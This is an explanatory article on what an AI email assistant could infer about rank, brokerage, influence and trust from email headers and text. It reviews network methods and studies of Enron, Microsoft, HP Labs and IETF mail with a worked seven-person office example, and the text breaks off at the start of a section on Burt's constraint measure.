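# What an AI assistant with access to email can infer about power and trust in an organization

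## What a mailbox records and how a network is built from it

An email assistant is a program that reads a person's mail to sort it, summarize it, draft replies or carry out tasks such as booking a meeting. Current assistants run on large language models, AI systems that interpret and produce text. The mailbox they read also contains a lot of information about its owner's organization, including who writes to whom, whom senders copy, who replies within minutes and who takes a week.

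For more than twenty years, researchers in computer science, sociology and management have used email records to try to work out who reports to whom, who has influence without holding a senior post, who connects departments that otherwise have little contact, and which colleagues are close. Many of their methods don't use the text of the messages. An assistant can often see both the records and the text, so this research gives a first idea of what it could infer about the people it serves.

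### Header and body

*Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008) sets out the standard that mail programs follow. A message starts with a header, a series of lines that each begin with a field name. An empty line separates the header from the body, which holds the text. Only the date and the author's address are required, but most messages include several more fields.

| Header field | What it holds |
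|---|---|
| From | The author's address |
| Sender | The address of the person who transmitted the message, if that was someone else |
| To | The main recipients |
| Cc | Others who receive a copy |
| Bcc | Recipients whose addresses the other recipients cannot see |
| Date | The time at which the writer finished the message |
| Message-ID | An identifier unique to the message |
| In-Reply-To, References | The identifiers of the message it answers and of earlier ones in the conversation |
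| Subject | A short line of text on the topic |

Some of these fields can hint at rank even in a single message. Resnick's example for the Sender field is a secretary who sends a message for another person. The secretary's address appears under Sender and the author's under From. Mail programs strip the Bcc field from the copies that To and Cc recipients get, so two mailboxes can hold different records of the same message, and only some of the people involved can see the full list of recipients.

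The date and reply fields together show how fast people answer, although researchers often use rougher rules. In *Automated Social Hierarchy Detection through Email Network Analysis*, Rowe, Creamer and colleagues (2007) used the time between a message to a colleague and the next message from that colleague as a measure of response time. They ignored gaps of more than three business days, since a message that arrives a week or two later may have nothing to do with the first one.

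Communication metadata means the facts about a message other than its text: sender, recipients, copy line, time, thread and size. Most of these come from the header section, and a mail system can measure the size without anyone reading the message. The subject line is also in the header section, but a person wrote it, and a subject such as "Your resignation" reveals most of what the body contains. A program that can read only headers may therefore still see some content.

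### Three kinds of access

What an assistant can infer depends on its access scope, meaning which mailboxes, fields and time period it may read and which actions it may take. Three kinds of access matter most here, and the large mail providers offer a version of each.

The narrowest access is to headers only. Google has a Gmail permission that lets an app view labels and headers but not the body of a message. Microsoft has added a similar one. Its announcement, *New basic read access to a users mailbox* (2019), gives the example of a customer database that updates itself when mail arrives. The database receives the time, the sender's address and the subject line, so Microsoft's headers-only access includes the subject.

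An assistant with access to one full mailbox can read both message headers and bodies, but only in the mailbox of the person it works for. By default, Microsoft lets users of its mail service grant an app this access without an administrator's approval. The one-mailbox view is the part of the email network that the assistant can see from that mailbox. It extends somewhat beyond the owner's correspondence, because the copy lines show who else took part in the same conversations.

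The widest kind of permission lets an app read the mail of everyone in the organization, even when no user is signed in. An administrator must approve it and can restrict the app to chosen mailboxes. Anyone who has the records from all or most mailboxes can map the whole organization's email network.

The fields an application can read don't depend on how many mailboxes it can access. Microsoft also offers headers-only access to all mailboxes, and much of the research on email networks relies on roughly that kind of data, which includes everyone's metadata but no message text. A personal assistant can typically read the full text of one person's mailbox but has no access to anyone else's.

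### Rank, influence, brokerage and trust

The formal hierarchy is the set of official reporting lines shown on an organization chart, and it leaves out much of how an organization works. *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (Josephs, Peng and Crawford, 2022) quotes an old comparison by the management scholars Krackhardt and Hanson, in which the formal organization is a company's skeleton and the informal one is its central nervous system.

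A small invented office makes the differences easier to see. Ana heads it. Ben and Carla report to Ana, Dev and Ema report to Ben, and Finn and Gita report to Carla.

Ana's post gives her the power to approve the budget. Gita has no staff, but she has been in the office for fifteen years, and Carla never picks a supplier without asking her first. Gita has informal influence, an ability to affect what others do or decide that does not come from official rank. Ema and Finn work on a joint project, and most of what Ben's team knows about Carla's team comes through them. They are brokers, people who connect others who otherwise have little contact. Brokers don't necessarily have much influence; Ema, for example, may only pass on files.

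Trust is the willingness to rely on someone at some risk to oneself. Suppose that Dev and Gita eat lunch together every day and have never exchanged an email. When Dev makes an expensive mistake, he tells Gita before anyone else. Ben and Ana email each other ten times a day, but Ben would not tell Ana about a mistake until he had fixed it. Researchers often estimate tie strength, meaning how close a relationship is, from how often two people write, whether both of them do, and how quickly they reply. By those signs, Ben and Ana have one of the strongest ties in the office. Email gives only indirect evidence of trust, which surveys measure by asking people about it.

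Some of these facts concern the AI assistant's own position. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. *Taken out of context* (2023) limits the term to a model's knowledge of how developers build, test and deploy models like it, and of which stage it is in. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also includes knowledge of how people will respond and what the model's supervisors are looking for. In an office, this broader sense covers whom the assistant works for, who can correct it and who decides what. Researchers can test for this knowledge through behaviour, and the term does not imply consciousness.

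### From messages to a network

An email network is a graph in which each point is an email account and represents a person. Rowe and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the researcher picks a threshold N and draws a line between every two accounts that exchanged at least N emails. A line does not show which of the two people wrote more, so researchers who want that information store a separate count for each direction.

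Josephs and colleagues built such a network for Microsoft itself by counting how many emails each employee sent to each other employee in May 2019. It had about 197,000 people and 24.6 million directed lines. The median employee had 166 lines, counting incoming and outgoing ones separately, so many of them can't represent close working relationships. A handful of accounts also sent mail to tens of thousands of people, probably through mailing lists. Unless a tie requires a minimum number of emails, a single announcement of this kind counts as a tie with everyone who received it.

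A threshold removes much of this. To draw a legible picture of email at Microsoft, Josephs and colleagues kept only pairs who had written to each other in both directions and exchanged at least 30 emails in the month. The main connected part of the remaining network had 3% of the original ties but 94% of the people. The threshold of 30 is a convention, not a natural boundary between real and superficial contact, and a different number would give a different network.

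### The seven-person office as a network

Suppose now that someone has a month of headers from all seven mailboxes in Ana's office and sets the threshold at ten messages. Nine pairs reach it:

- Ana–Ben and Ana–Carla
- Ben–Dev, Ben–Ema and Dev–Ema
- Carla–Finn, Carla–Gita and Finn–Gita
- Ema–Finn

Six of these lines match the reporting lines on the chart. Two more join colleagues who share a boss. The last one, which matters a great deal, joins Ema and Finn, who are on different teams.

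The simplest measure of a person's place in the network is degree, the number of people they exchange messages with. Ben, Carla, Ema and Finn each have a degree of 3. Ana, Dev and Gita each have a degree of 2. Degree doesn't distinguish the head of the office from two of her most junior staff.

Betweenness takes the whole network into account. It is the number of shortest paths between other people that run through a given person, with ties shared equally. In symbols, the betweenness of a person v is

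B(v) = Σ g(s,t,v) / g(s,t)

where the sum runs over every pair of other people s and t, g(s,t) is the number of shortest paths between them, and g(s,t,v) is the number of those paths that pass through v.

The office has 21 possible pairs of people. Nine pairs write to each other directly, so nobody is between them, and all the points come from the other twelve. The only shortest path between Ben and Finn is Ben–Ema–Finn, so Ema gets one point. Ben and Gita are three steps apart by two equally short paths, Ben–Ana–Carla–Gita and Ben–Ema–Finn–Gita. Each path counts for half, so Ana, Carla, Ema and Finn each get half a point.

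Ema scores 4. She gets a full point each for Ben and Finn, Dev and Finn, and Dev and Gita, and half a point each for Ben and Gita and for Carla and Dev. Ana scores 2. She gets a full point for Ben and Carla, whose only two-step path runs through her, and half a point for each of the two pairs with tied paths. Dev scores 0 because his only contacts, Ben and Ema, already write to each other, so no one needs to go through him.

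| Person | Place on the chart | Degree | Betweenness | Betweenness without the Ema–Finn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Head | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Ben | Reports to Ana | 3 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Carla | Reports to Ana | 3 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Dev | Reports to Ben | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ema | Reports to Ben | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Finn | Reports to Carla | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Gita | Reports to Carla | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The people with the highest betweenness scores are at the bottom of the chart. Someone who mistook betweenness for rank would conclude that Ema and Finn run the office and that Ana is less important than both of her deputies. The scores are a fairly good sign of brokerage, since Ema and Finn do connect the two teams. (The sociologist Ronald Burt devised another measure of brokerage, based on how far a person's contacts are also in contact with one another.) The scores don't show Gita's influence over Carla or the friendship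 between Gita and Dev.

The last column of the table shows how much a single email can change the result. If Ema and Finn had exchanged nine messages in the month instead of ten, their line would disappear, and every path between the two teams would pass through Ana. Her betweenness would rise from 2 to 9, the highest in the office, while Ema's and Finn's would fall to zero. Larger networks usually have more alternative paths and so tend to be less sensitive, but a few weak ties between departments can have the same kind of effect.

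### Why inference needs an outside check

These calculations produce a ranking for any set of messages, even when the ranking is meaningless. To find out whether a ranking means anything, researchers have to compare it with information from outside the mail. For formal hierarchy, the obvious choice is an organization chart. A chart cannot confirm claims about trust or informal influence, so researchers usually check those by surveying employees about whom they rely on or go to for advice.

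Josephs and colleagues point out that some earlier studies defined work groups as sets of people who email each other a lot, so using the same data to test how closely communication follows the organization's structure is circular. It is also hard to interpret a ranking that disagrees with the organization chart. Rowe and colleagues, who ranked Enron employees by their email, interpreted the differences among lower-ranked staff as insight into the "true social hierarchy" of the business unit. They may be right, but errors in the ranking would also produce such differences, and we can't distinguish the two explanations using the chart alone.

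### The Enron collection

Much of this research relies on email from Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, because companies rarely let outsiders study their internal mail. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission obtained a large quantity of Enron employees' email during its investigation and made it public. EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset* dates the release to March 26, 2003, and notes that the messages still contained personal information about employees.

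Most researchers know a repaired version of the Enron emails. According to the catalogue entry for the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015), Leslie Kaelbling of MIT bought the data, and a group at the research institute SRI fixed a number of integrity problems in it. The collection holds about half a million messages, without attachments, from about 150 people, mostly senior managers, sorted into their original folders. The distributors deleted some messages at the request of affected employees and filled in a placeholder address where a message had no recipient on record.

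Studies of Enron do not all use the same set of messages. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, started with 619,446 messages belonging to 158 users. They removed many folders that were computer-generated or full of duplicates, which left 200,399 messages. They grouped messages into a thread if the subject lines had the same words and the same people took part. About 62% of the messages belonged to a thread, and half of the threads had only two messages. The longest thread had 1,124 nearly identical messages, apparently spam, all in the deleted items of Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay. They demanded that he donate his proceeds from selling company stock. A program that judged Lay's working relationships by message volume alone would have to discard these messages first.

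The 158 Enron mailboxes contain mail to and from many other people whose own mailboxes are missing, so the network is detailed around the senior managers and patchy everywhere else. Rowe and colleagues mention signs that a significant number of emails had been lost or deliberately deleted. Josephs and colleagues note that Enron's full organization chart is not public, so researchers can check their results only against partial lists of job titles and reporting lines. Enron was also collapsing while people wrote these messages. Josephs and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that communication there cut across formal positions more during the crisis than in the months before it, so a method may perform quite differently on this mail than it would in a healthy firm.

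## Recovering the chain of command from email records

Studies that compare email records with a known organization chart or known job titles attempt one of three tasks. The easiest is sorting people into managers and non-managers. Ranking everyone by seniority is harder, and rebuilding the whole chart by identifying each person's boss is the hardest.

In Ana's seven-person office, there are 128 ways to mark each person as a manager or not, 5,040 ways to rank everyone without ties, and 117,649 possible charts with a single head. Completing one of these tasks doesn't complete the next. Someone who knows that Ana, Ben and Carla are the managers still doesn't know which of them Dev reports to, and neither does someone who has ranked all seven people correctly. A claim that email "reveals the hierarchy" could refer to success at any of the three tasks.

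### Ranking Enron's power traders

Rowe and colleagues tried to rank people with a program that gives each person a "social score" from 0 to 100. The program calculates the score from eleven measures, without using the text of any message.

Three of the measures concern the flow of mail. They are the number of emails a person sends and receives, the average time others take to answer, and a response score that combines the number of replies with their speed. The assumption is that people answer important colleagues faster.

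The other eight measure a person's position in the network. They include degree, betweenness, the average number of steps from the person to everyone else, and the clustering coefficient, which is the share of a person's contacts who are in contact with each other. They also include the hubs-and-authorities score, which is high for people with links to other well-placed people.

The remaining three measures involve cliques. A clique is a group in which everyone exchanges email with everyone else, and which has no room for another member on those terms. The program counts a person's cliques and also gives points for their size. A clique of n people is worth

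R = 2^(n−1)

so a clique of three is worth 4 points and a clique of ten is worth 512. A weighted version gives more credit for cliques whose members have a lot of mail and get fast replies. In Ana's office, Ana belongs to two cliques of two people, one with Ben and one with Carla, for a total of 4 points. Dev also gets 4 points, from the single clique he forms with Ben and Ema. The head of the office therefore ties with one of its most junior members.

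To combine the measures, the program rescales each one so that the lowest person gets 0 and the highest gets 100. For person i and measure x, the rescaled value is

C(i,x) = 100 × (x_i − min x) / (max x − min x)

and the social score is the weighted average

S(i) = Σ w_x C(i,x) / Σ w_x

where w_x is the weight of measure x. For response time, a low value is supposed to indicate importance, so that scale has to run the other way, although the printed formula doesn't show this.

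The user chooses the weights. Rowe and colleagues expected the right weights to vary between organizations, and they suggest adjusting them if the user finds the resulting chart inaccurate. That may suit an investigator who already knows part of the chart, but it makes the method hard to test, because a chart adjusted until it looks right partly reflects what the user already believed.

Several of the same researchers later removed this freedom. In *Discovering Organizational Hierarchy through a Corporate Ranking Algorithm*, Creamer, Stolfo and colleagues (2022) set the weights by principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of measures on which people differ most and doesn't require the organization chart. However, people's email habits may differ most in how much of their work they do by email, rather than by rank. The researchers compared their ranking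 with Enron's organization chart, pay lists and court proceedings, and describe the results as promising.

The original test covered 54 people in Enron's western power trading division. The division's head, Tim Belden, had the highest score, 75.7. His two administrative assistants came next, with 63.5 and 62.8, and a staff member without a managerial title was fourth, with 61.7.

The ranking was much less accurate further down. Two other vice presidents came 17th and 24th, and one director scored slightly below the senior receptionist, though the first fourteen places included three of the five directors who received scores. Rowe and colleagues conclude that they can consistently pick out the two or three most important people in a group. They count the assistants' high scores as a success, which is fair if "important" means well connected, but if it means senior, the program got one person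 right and the next three wrong.

They give no error rate for the ranking as a whole. They also ran the program on their own laboratory's email, where it clearly separated the professor, the doctoral students, the other students and outsiders, though a laboratory with one professor is a fairly easy case. They attribute the errors lower in Enron's hierarchy partly to employees in quite different jobs having similar patterns of mail.

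### Why assistants rank beside their bosses

The scores for Belden's division show that the assistants ranked high because of their connections. Each had fewer than half as many emails as Belden, but they belonged to 235 and 231 cliques, compared with his 236. They were on average 1.02 and 1.04 steps from everyone else in the network, while he was one step away. Most of the eleven measures depend on whom a person writes to, and an assistant who arranges meetings and passes on documents writes to much the same people as the boss does.

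The same thing happens in a very different organization. Sims, Sinitsyn and Eidenbenz (2014), in *Hierarchical and Matrix Structures in a Large Organizational Email Network*, analysed nearly complete email traffic records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a large American research centre. They mapped 25 days of mail between its units and ranked the units by betweenness. Of the top 20, 17 were operations units, which handle things such as safety and buildings, probably because these units serve most of the laboratory.

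Sims and colleagues also examined two research groups. In the smaller one, the two people with the highest betweenness were the group's managers, and the person with the third-highest worked in technical support. In the larger one, the managers were among the most central people, but administrative assistants, seminar organizers and project leaders had similar scores.

Announcements are another reason why support staff look powerful. Suppose that the head of an organization sends announcements to all N employees, that l managers report to the head, and that each of them sends announcements to N/l people. The same pattern repeats at each level below. Suppose also that, for each manager, a people in total send announcements on that scale, including the manager and any assistants who write on the manager's behalf. Then, x levels below the top, (al)^x people each write to N/l^x others. If n is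 the number of people who write to w others, it follows that

log n = [log(al) / log l] × (log N − log w)

In the laboratory's mail, the fraction in square brackets was about 2.47. Sims and colleagues assumed that four managers report to each higher manager (l = 4) and calculated that a was about 7, which would mean that each manager has six other people sending announcements. This estimate is very uncertain because they had no measurement of l. If l is 8, the same data give a value of about 21 for a. Whatever the true value of a, an assistant who sends announcements to a whole division has at least as many outgoing lines as the division's manager would.

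An assistant that infers rank from how central someone is in the email network can also miss managers. *Combining Machine Learning and Social Network Analysis to Reveal the Organizational Structures* (Nurek and Michalski, 2020) found that managers at a Polish manufacturing company were not always near the centre of its email network. The paper suggests that some managers may not need to communicate much, may use other channels, or may have staff who write for them.

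The Sender field can help a little here by showing that a manager's assistant sent a message for the manager, so a researcher can count it as the manager's. It doesn't help when assistants write in their own name. Job titles would settle many of these cases, but they usually appear in a directory or an email signature, and studies that use only metadata exclude both.

### Telling managers from everyone else

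Researchers have had more success when they only try to separate managers from other employees. Nurek and Michalski had nine months of email metadata for 154 office staff at the Polish company: 12 first-level managers, 8 second-level managers and 134 regular employees. They trained four standard machine-learning methods on sixteen features of each person's email, including centrality, cliques, how much the person's set of contacts changed from month to month, and how often they worked overtime or at weekends.

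The results are F1 scores rather than plain accuracy. For each group of employees, F1 combines the share of people the program put in the group who really belong there with the share of the group's real members it found. The final score is the average across groups, with each group weighted equally, which matters because managers are rare. A program that called all 154 people regular employees would be right 87% of the time but have an average F1 of only about 0.47.

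When employees were split into managers and everyone else, the best method scored 0.78, compared with 0.42 for random labels. When managers were further split into two levels, the best method scored 0.47, compared with 0.24 for random labels and about 0.31 for labeling everyone a regular employee. The methods had trouble distinguishing the two levels of management, which Nurek and Michalski attribute to having too few examples.

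They repeated the exercise with 130 people from Enron, whose seven ranks they reduced to three. The scores were higher, at 0.82 with two groups and 0.64 with three. All four figures are probably a little too high, because each is the best result from many combinations of settings.

The clustering coefficient was the most useful feature at the Polish company, and the number of people who wrote to a person was the most useful at Enron, but each was only slightly more useful than the rest. A rule that works in one company may therefore fail in another. Nurek and Michalski didn't check this by training a program on one company and testing it on the other.

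Another method starts with the known positions of some employees and spreads them through the network, giving each remaining person the most common position among their contacts. At the Polish company, this method gave the best results, even when it started with fewer than half of the positions. At Enron, it beat the other methods only when more than 70% of positions were already known. Starting with some known positions is more realistic than starting with none, because people inside an organization usually know some of their colleagues' titles.

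*Inferring Social Status and Rich Club Effects in Enterprise Communication Networks* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2015) uses two months of calls and text messages among 50 managers and 182 subordinates at an Asian telecommunications company. Managers had more contacts than subordinates did. Two managers also had at least twelve contacts in common on average, while two subordinates had about two in the call records and six in the text-message records.

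Their model estimates everyone's status together, so its estimate for one person affects its estimates for that person's contacts. It classified 85% of people correctly from their calls and 93% from their texts. Labeling everyone a subordinate would be correct 78% of the time, so using calls improved on that by only about seven percentage points. Three of the four simpler models they tried on the call data scored below 78%.

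They also applied the model to Enron's email and report an accuracy of 94%. This figure is hard to interpret because they count only 155 of the 22,477 people in the data as managers. If the test group had the same mix, a program that called everyone a subordinate would be right 99.3% of the time. The 94% is good evidence only if managers made up a much larger share of the test group.

Another possible problem is that the model identified managers by how complete their email records were. The number of managers, 155, is very close to the number of people whose mailboxes make up the Enron collection. If these are mostly the same people, the "managers" are also the people with the most complete records. That would help explain why Dong and colleagues saw a larger gap between managers and subordinates in email than in calls or texts.

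Namata, Getoor and Diehl, in *Inferring Organizational Titles in Online Communication*, avoided this difficulty by including only mailbox owners. They tried to assign 124 of them to six broad job titles from message counts alone. Random guesses would be right about 20% of the time. Using the total number of messages each person sent and received, they were right 53% of the time. Adding the number of messages each person exchanged with people known to hold each title raised this to 62%.

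Most of the errors were small. Of the twelve associates, for example, the program classified nine correctly and the other three as managers. It was about as accurate with only sent or only received mail as with both, which suggests that a partial record can be enough to roughly estimate someone's rank.

| Study | Data | Task | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurek and Michalski | Polish manufacturer, email | Two levels | F1 of 0.78 | 0.42 for random labels |
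| Nurek and Michalski | Polish manufacturer, email | Three levels | F1 of 0.47 | 0.24 for random labels |
| Nurek and Michalski | Enron, email | Two levels | F1 of 0.82 | 0.49 for random labels |
| Nurek and Michalski | Enron, email | Three levels | F1 of 0.64 | 0.33 for random labels |
| Dong and colleagues | Telecom company, calls | Manager or subordinate | 85% correct | 78% for "everyone is a subordinate" |
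| Dong and colleagues | Telecom company, texts | Manager or subordinate | 93% correct | 78% for "everyone is a subordinate" |
| Dong and colleagues | Enron, email | Manager or subordinate | 94% correct | 99.3% for "everyone is a subordinate", if the test had the same mix as the data |
| Namata and colleagues | Enron, email | Six job titles | 62% correct | 20% for random guesses |

Together, the rows suggest that metadata can separate managers from other staff well above chance but with frequent errors, and that finer distinctions are considerably harder. The rows can't be ranked against each other because F1 and accuracy are different measures and the groups differ in size.

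### A larger answer key for Enron

These Enron studies depended on small or improvised lists of titles. In 2012, Agarwal, Omuya, Harnly and Rambow published a larger reference hierarchy, which they called a gold standard, and used it to compare network methods with text methods. A simple network measure beat even the upper bound for the text-based approach of the time. Those text-based systems were far weaker than today's language models, so the result is little guide to what a current assistant could learn from the text. But network methods can still use the positions of two people who never write to each other, whereas a program that judges them by the messages between them has nothing to work with.

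The text of emails can also improve the network. Agarwal, Omuya and colleagues (2014), in *Enron corporation*, built a network from who mentions whom to whom. If Dev writes to Ben about Gita, the network records that Dev mentioned Gita to Ben. This network was better than the ordinary email network at predicting which of two people outranked the other. The best predictor was the number of different people mentioned in the emails a person received. One plausible reason is that managers receive reports and requests about many members of staff. An assistant who handles a manager's mail might receive them too, so this measure may not remove the error in Belden's division.

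More recent work on Enron has mostly addressed other questions. Bregolin (2025) uses the 2012 hierarchy and finds that higher-ranked employees use broader language, particularly when they provide information. *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* (2026) sorts each person's contacts into layers by closeness and doesn't try to infer rank. Neither changes the estimates of how well metadata recovers the chain of command.

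### Official roles outside a company

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a volunteer organization that writes technical standards for the internet. It does much of its work on public mailing lists and records who holds each office, so researchers can compare its email with known roles. Its area directors oversee broad fields of work. Below them are the chairs of individual working groups, then regular participants.

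*Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (Barnes, Karan and colleagues, 2023) covers 989,911 email interactions among 23,741 people on these lists. Its comparison with roles uses about 557,000 of those interactions, from June 2012, when reliable dates for the chairs' terms begin, to April 2021. The paper measures how people in known roles communicate. It doesn't try to infer anyone's role, but its results show what evidence a program would have for doing so.

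Office-holders stood out most clearly by how many discussions they started. Chairs made up 6–10% of active participants but started 30–50% of threads. Area directors were about 0.5% of participants and started 5–10% of threads. More messages went up the hierarchy than down, especially between regular participants and chairs. The balance between chairs and area directors shifted back and forth over the years.

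The upward flow is partly a result of how Barnes and colleagues built the network. Each line represents a reply, and they left out the first message of a thread if it went to the whole list. Someone who starts many threads will therefore receive many "upward" messages, even if those threads began with announcements from above.

They also found that new chairs sent an average of 67 emails in the year before their appointment and 77 in the year after, while new area directors sent 219 and then 209. Individuals varied very widely, but the averages suggest that people were already about as active before they took office. A program that looks for chairs by their email habits would probably also pick out very active participants who hold no office, and it could easily miss the date of an appointment.

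This is a useful check because the IETF is so unlike Enron, but the comparison has limits. IETF participants are volunteers, and a working group chair is not their boss the way a manager is an employee's. The lists also leave out private mail, where some of the more sensitive discussions probably take place.

### Rebuilding Microsoft's chart

The Microsoft study is the best test of the hardest task. Josephs and colleagues argue that earlier research on email and hierarchy used small, unrepresentative organizations. By contrast, they could compare Microsoft's whole email network with the company's reporting lines. The roughly 197,000 employees belonged to 88 teams, so the average team had more than 2,200 people and contained a large hierarchy of its own.

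Employees were much more likely to have email contact with teammates than with people on other teams. Josephs and colleagues report that 9.1% of possible connections within teams existed, compared with 0.2% of those between teams, so the rate was about 45 times as high within teams. These figures appear to be averages over teams, with small teams counting as much as large ones. Across the whole company, the 24.6 million connections are only about 0.06% of all possible ones, which is lower than either rate.

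Rates this far apart should make it fairly easy to tell which people belong together, but they don't show who is in charge. A program needs some asymmetry between people to work that out. Josephs and colleagues found one in replies. Whether an email got an answer depended partly on the two people's positions on the chart.

Centrality provides a weaker signal. *The Effects of Enterprise Social Media on Communication Networks* (2025) used Microsoft data from 2022 and 2023 to compare employees' centrality in the email network with their formal positions. Centrality had a correlation of 0.27 with the number of people under an employee and −0.21 with the employee's level, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. More central employees tended to be more senior, but there were many exceptions. This suggests that the good results from very small groups, such as finding the head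 of Belden's division, won't carry over to ranking everyone in a large company by centrality alone.

Josephs and colleagues tried three ways of rebuilding the reporting tree from email. One of them uses "agony", a measure that other researchers devised for online social networks. It assumes that links tend to point upwards, as when ordinary users follow celebrities. The program gives each person v a rank r(v), with higher numbers for more senior people. A message from u to v then has a cost of

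max(0, r(u) − r(v) + 1)

The program gives each message a penalty of 0 if it goes to someone more senior than the sender, 1 if it goes to someone at the same level, 2 if it goes to someone one level down, and so on. It looks for the set of ranks with the lowest total penalty. This gives each person a level, but finding their boss takes a further step.

Agony did not consistently do better than the baseline, perhaps because people at work usually answer each other. When two people write to each other, the formula gives a total of 2 whether they are at the same level or one level apart. At the same level, each direction adds 1. One level apart, the upward message adds 0 and the downward one adds 2.

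Suppose that mail goes both ways along all nine lines in Ana's office and that the program counts each direction once. The program then gives the same penalty, 18, to the correct ranks, to a chart with Ana at the bottom and the juniors at the top, and to a chart in which all seven people are equals. Real mail is less even, and unanswered messages break some of the ties, but not necessarily in favour of the correct ranks.

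The distance-based method looks for a tree in which people who email each other a lot are only a few reporting steps apart. It also failed to beat the baseline consistently. One likely difficulty is that most pairs of employees never write to each other, even within a team, so the mail gives no direct measure of the distance between them. Another is that the people who email each other most may not be the closest on the chart. Dev and Ema are two steps apart on the chart, because the path between them goes through Ben, but they may well write to each other more than either writes to him.

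The third method, the maximum spanning tree, did better. It finds the set of lines that connects everyone, contains no loops and has the largest possible total number of emails. To build it, a program goes through the pairs from the most emails to the fewest and keeps each line unless it would complete a loop. Here is how this might work in Ana's office, with invented numbers of emails:

| Pair | Emails | Does the program keep the line? | Is it a reporting line? |
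|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Ana–Carla | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Carla–Gita | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben–Dev | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Dev–Ema | 35 | Yes | No |
| Ben–Ema | 30 | No, it would complete a loop | Yes |
| Ema–Finn | 28 | Yes | No |
| Carla–Finn | 25 | No, it would complete a loop | Yes |
| Finn–Gita | 20 | No, it would complete a loop | No |

The program finds four of the six reporting lines. Given that Ana is the head, it correctly places Ben and Carla directly under her. But it wrongly makes Dev the boss of Ema, because Ema writes to Dev slightly more than to Ben, and it makes Ema the boss of Finn, who is in Carla's team. Without being told that Ana is the head, the program cannot determine which end of the tree is the top.

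In the real data, too, Josephs and colleagues recovered the top of the hierarchy better than the bottom. As in the invented office, the likely reason is that people who share a boss often do similar work and write to each other constantly, sometimes more than they write to the boss, and there are far more such people near the bottom of a company. Rowe and colleagues used a completely different method and had the same trouble with Enron's lower ranks. These methods are therefore least reliable for reporting lines near the bottom of the chart, where most employees are.

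## Finding brokers and informal leaders

An organization chart doesn't show whose advice decides which supplier gets a contract, or which two colleagues keep a pair of departments in touch. Researchers who look for these people in email therefore need to check their results against another outside source, such as interviews or votes.

### Groups that cross the chart at HP Labs

In *Email as Spectroscopy*, Tyler, Wilkinson and Huberman looked for informal groups at HP Labs, the research organization where they worked. They began with 878,765 messages logged between November 2002 and February 2003, and used only the sender and recipients of each. They dropped mail to or from outsiders and messages with more than ten recipients, many of which were announcements to the whole laboratory. That left 185,773 messages among 485 employees.

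Two people counted as connected if they had exchanged at least 30 messages, with at least five in each direction. The resulting network had 367 people and 1,110 connections. It left out almost a quarter of the employees, including some who wrote few emails or used a different mail system. An informal leader who prefers to settle things in person could easily be one of them.

To divide the network into groups, Tyler and colleagues applied betweenness to lines instead of people. The betweenness of a line is the number of shortest paths that run along it. Lines inside a close group have low values because there are many other routes, while a line between two groups has a high value because most paths from one group to the other must use it. The program works as follows:

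1. Calculate the betweenness of every line.
2. Remove the line with the highest value.
3. Recalculate all the values, since the paths that used that line now take other routes.
4. Repeat until the network has split into pieces that are not worth dividing further.

A piece with fewer than six people counts as one community, because the smallest network that can contain two viable communities is two triangles joined by one line. A larger piece of N people counts as one community when no line in it has a betweenness above N − 1. A line to someone with only one contact has a betweenness of exactly N − 1, so a further cut would probably only split off one person.

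In Ana's office, the line between Ema and Finn has a betweenness of 7, Ana's two lines have 5 each, and no other line has more than 3.5. The limit for seven people is 6, so the program removes the Ema–Finn line. All paths between the two teams now run through Ana, and her two lines tie at 12. Ana ends up in a community with Carla's team if the program cuts her line to Ben, or with Ben's team if it cuts her line to Carla.

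Neither result is wrong, and Tyler and colleagues used this kind of ambiguity. They ran the program 50 times, partly randomizing the order of removal, and counted how often each person landed in each community. In one community, five people appeared in all 50 runs, and three others appeared in 29, 15 and 7. Ana would appear with each team in about half of the runs, which fairly describes someone who belongs to both.

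The program found 66 communities with an average of 8.4 members. That is about 550 memberships among 367 people, so many people must have belonged to more than one community. According to the company directory, 49 of the communities lay entirely within one laboratory or unit, and someone with the organization chart could have guessed many of these. The other 17 crossed unit boundaries, so they are the best candidates for groups that no chart shows.

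Tyler and colleagues then interviewed 16 people from seven communities, three of which crossed boundaries. They showed each person the list of members and asked whether it made sense, who was missing and who didn't belong. All 16 recognized the group. Eleven described it as their department, four as a project team and one as a discussion group. Nine said nobody was missing, and ten said everyone on the list belonged. Most of the others named at most one person who was missing and one who didn't belong.

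One community consisted of a project manager, a researcher who had designed a piece of computer hardware and an engineer who was adapting it for a printer. They came from three laboratories. "I'm completely out of this group, organization-wise," the engineer said.

The interviews were a lenient test. People shown a list of colleagues they write to every week will usually find something the group has in common, and Tyler and colleagues didn't include invented groups to see whether anyone would reject them. The interviews also couldn't reveal communities the program had missed.

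### Did the HP study find leaders?

The evidence on leaders is weaker than the evidence on groups. Tyler and colleagues drew the network with a program that pulls linked people together and pushes everyone else apart. The 23 people closest to the centre were on average 2.05 levels below the laboratory's director, while the averages for people further out ranged from 3.43 to 4.01. This result concerns formal managers, whom the organization chart already shows.

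Each of the seven communities discussed in the interviews had a manager or coordinator, whom the interviewees identified. The program listed only the members of each community, so it found informal groups but did not identify who led them.

A group of six senior people appeared near the edge of the drawing. They managed relations with universities and reported directly to the head of HP Labs, but no other groups reported to them. In *Information Dynamics in the Networked World*, Huberman and Adamic conclude that the program placed them correctly, because their work was not central to the laboratory's daily activity. This is sensible, but the chart can't confirm it, just as it couldn't confirm the "true social hierarchy" that Rowe and colleagues saw at Enron.

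### Structural holes and constraint

Ronald Burt's work offers a more direct way to look for brokers. A structural hole is a gap between two of a person's contacts who have little to do with each other. Someone with many such gaps around them hears different things from different people and can choose what to pass on. Burt's measure, constraint, is high when a person's contacts are few or closely tied to one another, and low when there are many gaps. A low score therefore means more brokerage. The constraint on person i is

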